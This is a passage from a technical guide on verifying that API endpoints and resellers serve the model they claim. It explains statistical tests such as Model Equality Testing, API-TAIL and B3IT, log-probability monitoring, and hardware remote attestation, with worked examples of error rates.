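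The GPT-5 result is the hardest to believe as it stands. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a much smaller gap than expected for a model with 9 billion parameters. The official GPT-5's answers were 13.1 away from the GPT-5 reference, while the resellers' answers were 20.9 and 23.5 away from the GLM-4-9B reference. LLMmap reports the nearest model on its list even if that model is not a close match, so the endpoints may have served a model that wasn't on the list.

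Gemini 2.5 Flash had the reverse problem. It matched the right fingerprint at all three resellers but lost more than half its score on a medical exam and 40 to 43 points on a legal test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its thinking turned off or cut back. Less thinking should also hurt performance on competition mathematics, but Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of two endpoints' answers, found no significant difference on AIME at any of the three. A problem specific to the multiple-choice tests, such as a badly handled answer format, seems at least as plausible.

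On AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests, models accessed through resellers again scored sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the same models accessed through their developers, as in the safety test described earlier. Under one attack, GPT-5-mini's harmfulness score was 0.05 through reseller A and 0.01 through OpenAI. Under another attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.82 through the resellers and 0.95 through Google.

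Price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost, but 24 endpoints at three resellers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless say the result refutes the idea that paying more buys more faithful service.

Zhang and colleagues take a lower exam score to show that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but not why. When a fingerprint matches a specific other model, they call it evidence consistent with substitution. They don't claim proof for any endpoint, because nobody outside the reseller could see which model was running. They use the phrase "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint is sold as one model but its fingerprint matches another, and add that this does not establish intent. That is an odd use of "deceptive", since an accidental misrouting would produce the same match, and readers who see only the phrase will probably assume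 fraud.

### How often a flag is right

Zhang and colleagues measured their method's error rates on six endpoints they set up themselves. Three served the claimed model. The others served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the tests on the first three endpoints and missed the substitution in 5% of the tests on the others. Every substitute was on LLMmap's list of models, so it may miss substitutions more often when the substitute isn't on the list.

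A 3% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 97% of flags are right. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 endpoints and 2% of them, or 20, serve the wrong model. The test catches 19 of those. It also flags 3% of the 980 correct endpoints, or about 29. Only 19 of the 48 flagged endpoints, about 39%, actually serve the wrong model. In general, if a share q of endpoints is wrong, f is the false-alarm rate and m is the share of substitutes missed, the chance that a flag is right is

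q(1 − m) ÷ [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]

The table keeps the 5% miss rate and adds a column for a 20% false-alarm rate, which the adapted LLMmap had when Wang and colleagues added system prompts.

| Share of endpoints that are wrong | Flags that are right, at 3% false alarms | Flags that are right, at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 9% |
| 10% | 78% | 35% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% |

A flag is therefore more likely to be false than correct at a developer's own service, where wrong models are presumably rare, but the same flag is strong evidence of a wrong model at an anonymous reseller. In the audit of 24 endpoints, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce less than one false flag on average, and even a 20% rate would produce at most about five. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain all 11 flags, though they could account for several.

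A passed test is more reassuring when wrong models are rare. In the example with 1,000 endpoints, 952 pass and only one of those is wrong. But an evaluator who initially thinks an endpoint is as likely to be wrong as right should still put the chance that it is wrong at about 5% after a pass.

Repeating the same probes after a flag may add little, because a hidden system prompt would probably cause the same false alarm again. A test whose errors have different causes is better, such as one based on tool choices after a flag based on text. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 18 of the 19 wrong endpoints would also fail the second test, along with about one of the 29 correct ones. A double flag would then be right about 95% of the time.

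## Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy and watching for changes

An evaluator who has a trusted copy of the intended model can collect answers from both the copy and the endpoint, then test whether the two sets could have come from the same model with the same settings. AgentProv does this with tool choices. The evaluator doesn't need to know which of sixty other models the endpoint resembles most, so the test can work even for a substitute that nobody has fingerprinted. The trusted copy can be open weights that the evaluator runs, or the developer's own service if the suspect endpoint belongs to a reseller.

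The Endpoint Accuracy Index also uses trusted copies, but it compares test scores, so it misses any difference that leaves accuracy unchanged. Comparing the answers themselves can reveal much smaller differences. Many of these are harmless, and it is hard to find a test that ignores them but still detects a different model.

### False alarms and power

Suppose a trusted copy of Corvid 3, the fictional model from earlier, answers "heads" half the time when asked to flip a coin. An evaluator sends the same request to a suspect endpoint 20 times. The *null hypothesis* is that the endpoint and the trusted copy do not differ, so the endpoint should also answer "heads" with probability 50%. The evaluator decides beforehand to flag the endpoint if it gives 5 heads or fewer, or 15 or more. This test flags an endpoint that does serve Corvid 3 by chance about 4% of the time, which is its *false-alarm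 rate*.

Suppose the endpoint instead serves a smaller model that answers "heads" 80% of the time. The test's *power* against this substitute, meaning the chance of getting 15 or more heads, is 80%. If the smaller model answers only a quarter of the requests, heads come up 57.5% of the time and the power drops to 9%. With 200 requests and about the same false-alarm rate, the power rises to 53%.

Many tests also give a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An evaluator who accepts a 5% false alarm rate flags the endpoint when p is below 0.05. A pass is weak evidence that the endpoint matches the trusted copy if the test has low power. In the example with 20 requests, an endpoint that sends a quarter of them to the smaller model would pass 91% of the time.

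### Why the same model gives different answers

Most variation between answers is deliberate, because at any temperature above 0 the software picks tokens at random. But answers also vary at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends on the graphics card, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then change.

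An evaluator can't expect a hosted endpoint to match a trusted copy word for word, even when both run the same model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to one request repeated 1,000 times at temperature 0. Engineers can remove this variation on fixed hardware and software, but different hosts seldom use the same setup. The serving program alone can change the output, so *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five serving programs with Hugging Face's Transformers library while holding the rest of the setup fixed.

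Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying answers. The evaluator requests an answer at temperature 0, feeds it to the trusted copy, and checks at each position whether the copy would have chosen the same token. The copy is given the endpoint's earlier tokens instead of its own, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. If the provider shares the random seed, the method also works at higher temperatures. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match, and 300 tokens are enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly.

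They set the cutoff by running the intended model on all the hardware they consider acceptable and measuring how much the results vary. Accepting a wider range of hardware makes small changes harder to detect. For one model, when they allowed two types of graphics card, the test had trouble detecting a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of ordinary text. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from the reference and from the endpoint, then checks whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources. A function called a *kernel* measures how alike two answers are. The one Gao and colleagues prefer counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, or the same character if the endpoint returns only text.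 The distance between the two sources is the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

MMD = (average match within the reference's answers) + (average match within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

Suppose the reference returns "the river rose" and "the river fell", and the endpoint returns "the water rose" and "the water fell". The two reference answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. When each reference answer is paired with each endpoint answer, half the pairs match in two positions and half in one, for an average of 1.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both sources had the same distribution of answers, the MMD would be close to 0. Shuffling the answers between the two groups many times, as in AgentProv, shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

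Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With ten answers per passage and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with *watermarks*, statistical patterns that a provider adds to mark its text. It caught every complete swap of one model for another except those between close relatives in the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code. The test can therefore help detect a wrong checkpoint even when the passages are unrelated to the difference in training.

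In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing" audited 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. It accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of each model as correct and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This rule reduces false alarms but also makes the test less likely to detect a real difference. The test still flagged 11 endpoints, including all four at Perplexity. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but that doesn't mean Perplexity was serving another model.

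A flag also doesn't mean that a benchmark score is wrong. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. An evaluator with a flagged endpoint still has to find out whether the difference affects the evaluation.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing needs repeated answers to the same prompts. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer from the endpoint per prompt, so the prompts can be ordinary requests or the evaluation's own questions. The evaluator has to run the model locally, because the test also uses 100 answers to each prompt from the local copy, along with that copy's token probabilities.

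The local copy ranks every possible next token by probability, with rank 1 the most probable. The score of an answer is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made entirely of rank 1 tokens scores 0 and a more unusual answer scores higher. The evaluator calculates r, the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, with ties broken at random.

If the endpoint serves the same model in the same way, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To check this across n prompts, the evaluator sorts the values of r from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

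ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spread values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give ω² = 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61, because the endpoint's answers are consistently more unusual than the local copy's.

With a budget of 100 requests, the rank test usually had more power than MMD, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. For 4-bit quantization, the rank test's power, averaged over every possible share of substituted answers, ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 across three small models. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's refusals were much easier to detect, with power of 0.86 or more.

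A formatting quirk distorted the MMD test's results at a real host. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, which shifted every later character by one position. MMD flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged it in 21%.

Even changing the graphics card increased false alarms. With the same Llama model on two types of card, the rank test flagged a difference in 9% of trials and MMD in 14%, although both should have done so in only 5%. In Wang and colleagues' tests of AgentProv, adding a short system prompt had a larger effect.

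### API-TAIL

Companies that serve the right model still choose different temperatures, system prompts and *repetition penalties* (settings that make a model less likely to reuse words), and they seldom document all of these. *API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, called a *composite null*, that the endpoint serves the claimed model under any one of a list of legitimate configurations.

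A higher temperature makes all the answers slightly more unusual, while a substitute model that answers one request in ten makes a few answers very unusual. API-TAIL uses this difference to detect substitutes. It corrects for the general shift and then counts the answers that are still unusual.

It needs the claimed model's weights and one answer to each of about 200 prompts. The local copy calculates each token's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability. It also calculates the surprisal to expect at that position and its variance, given all the tokens that could have come next. The standardized score of an answer at temperature T is

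z(T) = (sum of surprisal − sum of expected surprisal) ÷ √(sum of variances)

Suppose a model writes a 30-token answer and has two options at every position, one with probability 90% and the other 10%. A typical answer contains three of the unlikely tokens and has z = 0. An answer with eight of them has z = 3.04.

The evaluator doesn't know which temperature the provider used, so API-TAIL tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which all the answers' scores sum to nearly 0. This *temperature alignment* also removes much of the effect of other settings, since they shift the whole batch as well. API-TAIL then counts the answers with z above 3.

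The threshold for this count comes from simulated audits. TokenRhythm ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, precisions and a default system prompt. For each configuration, it found the count that 95% of honest audits stay at or below, and it used the largest of these counts as the threshold. If three configurations gave 3, 4 and 7, the threshold would be 7, and an endpoint with 8 unusual answers would fail.

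In October 2026 they reported tests on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, two open models that many companies serve through OpenRouter. On 26 honest endpoints with ordinary settings, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. The researchers analysed ten other endpoints separately because these used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. One that added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A reseller's customer might consider those failures false alarms, but an evaluator whose specification has no system prompt would want to know that one had been added.

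To measure power, they mixed answers from other models into the claimed model's answers. They tested 16 settings, which differed in the substitute, the claimed model, and the length and sampling of the answers. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by the substitute, power was at least 0.69 in 13 settings. The three settings with lower power all used Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, as the substitute.

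| Source of the Qwen3.6-27B answers | Answers | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party host | Up to 30 tokens | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Third-party host | Up to 400 tokens, default sampling | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Developer's own platform | Up to 30 tokens | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Developer's own platform | Up to 400 tokens, default sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the power was only 0.07 even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. The third-party host's version of the same older model was much easier to detect, so a substitute's serving settings can hide it. This is a serious weakness here, because an outdated alias or a wrong checkpoint gives an evaluator an older release from the same family.

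The threshold's accuracy also depends on the list of configurations. When the researchers left repetition and similar penalties off the list, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269. An evaluator who uses API-TAIL on a new model has to find out how hosts usually serve that model and generate a new set of simulated audits. After that, each audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics card.

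### Why the two earlier tests lost their power

In the same study, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test both had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution on short answers. Their thresholds were too high because they had to cover the same legitimate configurations as API-TAIL's.

Suppose a test uses the average surprisal per token, which is 1.0 when an honest provider sets the temperature to 0.5 and 1.6 when it sets it to 1. A substitute's answers average 3.0. If the substitute writes 10% of the answers at an endpoint with temperature 0.5, the average rises to 1.2. A tester who knows the temperature could flag that increase, but one who doesn't can't, because the test must also accept an honest endpoint at 1.6. API-TAIL had the same problem when the researchers removed the alignment step and fixed the temperature at 1, which reduced its power to zero in three of the four combinations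 of model and answer type.

These were adapted versions of the two tests. The adapted Model Equality Testing, for example, used two answers per prompt from each side, where the original used about ten. The researchers also ran a check closer to the original, with ten answers per prompt, and its power was still zero at substitution rates of up to 25%. TokenRhythm chose the configurations and developed the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues or Zhu and colleagues, because both reported good power on the assumption that the evaluator knew the settings. An evaluator who controls the endpoint's settings, or has them in writing from the provider, can still use the earlier tests.

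### Closed models

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights. When a reseller offers a closed model, the evaluator can instead use the developer's official service as the trusted copy. Miao, Huang and colleagues do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), using five multiple-choice questions similar to Bruckner's one-word tasks. They ask the official service each question 1,000 times and the reseller 50 times, then compare how often each option comes up. For four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, this method gave the correct verdict in more than 99.5% of simulated audits. The 250 requests to the reseller cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The official sample cost at most $0.96 and can be reused in later audits.

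These were complete swaps, which are the easiest kind to detect. Miao and colleagues also found that a minor change of settings could trigger a flag for some models, and they point out that text alone isn't enough to tell whether a difference comes from another model or from something else in the serving software. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, similarly found that a test using requests for random numbers and strings flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software.

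Before sending anything to the suspect endpoint, their test uses a small trial on known models to calculate how many requests it will need. Other evaluators could copy this step, which can also show that a particular substitute is too similar to detect with a reasonable number of requests. On pairs of models that passed the trial, the test had an average power of 0.85 for detecting 30% substitution, with a false-alarm rate of 0.017.

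No trusted copy exists when the evaluator suspects the developer's own service, or when the developer alone hosts an unreleased snapshot. A second official platform helps only a little, since a difference between the two would not show which one is wrong. The evaluator can still compare the endpoint with its own earlier results, which reveals changes but can't show that the first measurement was right. If the developer loaded the wrong checkpoint on the first day and left it there, every later comparison will pass, and only the developer's records or evidence from its machines could then reveal the mistake.

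### Log-probability tracking

Comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones is useful because hosted models change without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025, which made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

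Some endpoints return log-probabilities, which contain much more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These fluctuate from one request to the next because of rounding, so the method averages them over several requests. It compares two periods with the statistic

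S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability in period 1 − mean log-probability in period 2|

If the log-probabilities of three tokens change from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.53, −1.10 and −3.05, the average absolute change, S, is (0.03 + 0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.06. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

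Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The researchers had no way to confirm the suspected changes. Two of the four providers they contacted replied, and both declined to share details. In at least one case, the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

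Overall, endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. At that rate, a four-day evaluation has about a 1% chance of including a change, and a 30-day evaluation has about a 7% chance. Fireworks endpoints changed an average of 2.2 times per year, so the chance over 30 days would be about 16%.

The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities.

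### B3IT and Stability Monitor

B3IT (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's text output. It uses *border inputs*, very short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, rounding noise determines which one the model returns, so both appear over repeated requests. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token nearly every time.

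Low temperatures make this very sensitive. A model assigns each token a score called a *logit*, and the probabilities depend on the differences in logits divided by the temperature. If a change in the weights puts one of two tied tokens ahead by 0.05, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 51%. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99%.

To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked for up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The evaluator records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then later sends each input three more times. If a border input has two equally likely answers, all three new answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, so a match on one input is weak evidence of a change. The chance of a match on all five is 0.1%.

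Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. Requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to Ministral-3-14B, which has twice as many parameters. B3IT doesn't work well on models that hide their reasoning, because the evaluator can't see the first token they write. After a change, the evaluator may also have to search for new border inputs.

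*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every endpoint. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into embeddings, and compares them with a baseline set using the *energy distance*. This is twice the average distance between the two sets minus the average distance within each set.

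A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour gives more than one false alarm a day on average. To avoid this, Stability Monitor combines the evidence from successive checks and declares a change only when the total passes a fixed limit. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. A change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect, which would be too slow for most evaluations if checks ran every few hours.

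In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded a change at almost every check of Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra, and none on Moonshot AI's own service. An endpoint that changes this often has no stable baseline, so an evaluator should choose another host. In December, Stability Monitor recorded a change at the host Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The tool had correctly detected a change, but this wasn't evidence of a different model.

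### Choosing a test

The right test depends mostly on whether the evaluator has the weights and knows the endpoint's settings.

| What the evaluator has | Test | Cost | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, and an endpoint that respects temperature 0 | Replay on the trusted copy | A few hundred tokens or more, plus local computing | 4-bit quantization, sampling errors | Needs cutoffs for every acceptable type of hardware |
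| Weights and known settings | Rank-based uniformity test | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Another model, a hidden jailbreak prompt, some 4-bit versions | Weak against 8-bit quantization |
| Weights but unknown settings | *API-TAIL* | 200 requests, under $0.16 | Another model in 10% of answers | Can miss the previous release completely |
| A trusted source of text with the same settings | Model Equality Testing | About 250 answers from each side, under $1 | A complete swap, quantization, fine-tuning | System prompts and formatting cause false alarms |
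| The official service for a closed model | Multiple-choice comparison by Miao and colleagues | 250 requests, under $0.05, plus a stored reference | A complete swap | A change of settings can cause a flag |
| Only the endpoint's past, with log-probabilities | Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Very small changes | Few endpoints return the data |
| Only the endpoint's past, as text | B3IT | About $2 a year for hourly checks | Very small changes | Hidden reasoning |
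| Only the endpoint's past, with the same prompts for all endpoints | Stability Monitor | 800 short requests per check | New model, version, quantization or serving software | Slow to notice small changes of settings |

A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning will also react to a new graphics card. That is acceptable if the result only prompts a closer look, but not if the evaluator will publish it as a verdict.

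### When to run the checks

As with the specification, the evaluator should choose the test, the number of requests and the false-alarm rate before the run. The evaluator should also compare the trusted copy with itself, using samples from a busy hour and a quiet one. If the test finds a difference between them, it is too sensitive for this purpose.

A four-day run has 96 hourly checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

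Short probes such as "x" also can't detect a fallback that depends on the topic. If the evaluator has the weights, the rank-based test and *API-TAIL* avoid this problem, because they can use the evaluation's own answers. A model's answers to a narrow set of exam questions may vary less than its answers in ordinary chat, so the evaluator should first calibrate the test on similar questions.

| Time | Check | If it fails |
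|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Compare the trusted copy with itself | Choose a less sensitive test or widen the list of acceptable settings |
| Before the run | Compare the endpoint with the trusted copy, with the harness and account that the run will use | Look for differences in settings and formatting first, then repeat with new samples |
| Before the run | Record a baseline of log-probabilities or border inputs | If the endpoint is unstable from the start, use another host |
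| During the run | Repeat the cheap check every hour and save the time of every answer | Pause, repeat the full comparison and ask the provider what changed |
| After the run | Repeat the full comparison with the trusted copy | Use the hourly checks to find when the change happened |
| After the run | With open weights, test the saved answers topic by topic | Examine the most unusual answers and their served-model fields |
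| After the run | Without a trusted copy, compare new answers to the first day's prompts with the originals | Treat the answers before and after the change as two systems |

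## Obtaining proof from the machine that runs the model

When only the developer hosts a model, evidence that the developer loaded the wrong checkpoint from the start has to come from the developer's side. Hardware can sign a statement of what a machine has loaded, and the developer can record parts of the computation or prove that they ran correctly. Some evaluators can also send their own staff into the company.

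### How remote attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, so an administrator can switch the environment off but can't read or alter what is inside. *Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere find out what is running there. For Corvid 3, the fictional model from earlier, it could work like this:

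1. The host starts the environment from a disk image that contains the operating system and the serving program. The processor hashes the image and stores the result, called a *measurement*, in a protected register.
2. The serving program loads the weights, hashes the files and adds that hash to the measurements.
3. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the environment.
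4. The evaluator sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement containing this number, the measurements and the public key, using a signing key that nobody can extract from the chip.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares each measurement with its expected value.
6. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the test questions with the environment's public key and sends them.

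Software can add to a register but can't overwrite it. Each addition replaces the old value with

new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the new item)

so the final value depends on everything the machine loaded, in order. If an operator loads one checkpoint and then replaces it with another, the register doesn't match the value for the second checkpoint alone. The random number in step 4 prevents anyone from passing off last month's statement as a new one.

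The hash from step 2 would expose the earlier mix-up between step-19000 and step-190000 before the evaluator asks a single question.

The serving program computes the hash of the weights, so the evaluator needs a reason to trust that program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a solution for secret weights in which the program is open source and the measurements identify it. The evaluator can then read the code and confirm that it hashes the weights correctly. An auditor can also certify that weights with a given hash achieved a certain score, for example on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents. Any customer who later receives the same hash knows that the score belongs to the weights they are using.

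Large models run on graphics cards, so the protection has to cover the cards too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent NVIDIA hardware. The card starts in a protected mode, and the system encrypts the links between processor and card and between cards. The evaluator receives one signed report from the processor and another from the card.

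### Tying each answer to the environment

The statement in step 4 shows what the machine had loaded when the test began, but not that the same machine answered question 140. It helps to encrypt the questions so that only the environment can read them. Better still, the environment can sign every answer.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this. The auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions, the provider uploads encrypted weights, and neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions. A public log stores the statement. When the provider later offers the model to users, a new environment hashes the loaded weights and stops if the hash doesn't match the logged one. Each answer comes with a signature that covers the hash of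 the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that this prevents human mistakes such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model. A stub connected by accident would also fail, because it has no signing key. The published protocol doesn't protect against replayed messages, so a cached answer could still arrive with its old, valid signature. An evaluator can fix this by requiring a fresh random number in each signed answer.

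The prototype was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. It served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics card. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 on the card. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for a processor without the protected environment. A test with 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost only about $12 but take 30 hours.

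Limited memory also forced the researchers to use 4-bit weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the protected model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, which also had a longer context. If an evaluator's specification required 16-bit weights, the signed proof would have shown that they had tested the wrong system. The prototype can sign a statement that the 4-bit file was made from the 16-bit one, but that doesn't show the two would score the same.

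Some companies already sell attested access to models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. If a policy approves several versions, the evaluator has to find out which one was running. The company Tinfoil uses software called Modelwrap to include a commitment to the model's weights in the measurement of the environment. Customers buy these services mainly for privacy, but an evaluator can use the same evidence to identify the model.

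### Are tests of the answers good enough?

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the main software-only methods and concluded that none was reliable against a determined cheat. Most of their tests tried to distinguish a model from a copy quantized to 8 bits:

- They trained four kinds of text classifier on the answers of four models and their 8-bit copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than a coin flip.
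- They asked models about their own size and precision. Fewer than 5% of these questions got a reliable answer.
- They applied Model Equality Testing, the comparison of two sets of text described earlier. Its power stayed below 20% for three small models. For 70-billion-parameter models, it fell to about the false-alarm rate of 5% when the 8-bit copy wrote a fifth of the answers.
- They compared hosted models with local copies at temperature 0. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly.

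An evaluator who is mainly worried about accidents can rely on software-only methods more than the abstract of a later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests when it calls them "fundamentally unreliable". Someone who forgets a setting isn't trying to avoid detection, and newer tests such as API-TAIL usually detect a different model even if it writes only 10% of the answers. The 8-bit copies were hard to detect because they behaved so much like the originals. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.84%, so missing that substitution would hardly have changed the result.

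The case for hardware attestation is much stronger when the model is closed and unreleased, because the evaluator needs only the expected hashes, not the weights or a trusted copy of the model.

Cai and colleagues also served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 card with and without the protection, to measure how much it slowed the model.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
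|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

Providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token, so the last row matters most to them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a similar overhead, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Larger models probably have less overhead because they do more computation for each piece of data that crosses the encrypted link.

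The cost is too low to justify refusing attestation during a safety test. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier, since the provider has to set up the hardware and agree to share the evidence. Closed serving software is another problem, because an outsider who receives the hash of a secret program learns that the program hasn't changed, but not what it does.

### How a valid attestation can mislead

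The evaluator may have the wrong expected hash. Suppose an engineer copies the hash for Corvid 3's specification from the wrong folder, step-19000, and the server loads the same folder. The signature is valid and the hashes match, but the test measures the wrong checkpoint. To catch this, the evaluator should get the expected hash from a separate source, such as a record that the training team signed when it saved the checkpoint.

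A router in front of the environment can send some requests elsewhere, and a harness that checks the attestation once and then sends ordinary requests to the router's address won't detect this. Encrypting the questions with the environment's key solves the problem, but it also stops the router from screening them for dangerous content, so the provider would have to move its safety classifiers inside the environment. That would help the evaluator, because the measurements would then cover the classifiers and their fallback rule. The evaluator should still check whether the measured software forwards requests to another machine, since software that does so can have a valid measurement.

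Anything that arrives after startup, such as a system prompt, a temperature setting or a replacement adapter, can also change the answers without changing the startup measurement. The signed record of each answer should therefore include a hash of the full token sequence the model received, along with the settings and any adapter. A signature over only the user's question would miss text that the provider added before it.

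Trusted execution environments may also be vulnerable to physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, they are designed to stop attackers who control software, such as the operating system. Someone with access to the hardware may be able to do more, so customers also depend on the cloud company to guard its machines. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic about memory encryption as a defence against physical attacks, though they cite several weaknesses that other researchers have found, and their design still requires trust in the hardware vendor. Physical attacks matter if the evaluator suspects the company that owns the machines, but they hardly matter when the concern is accidental errors, which don't involve tampering with chips.

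### Recording the model's internal activations

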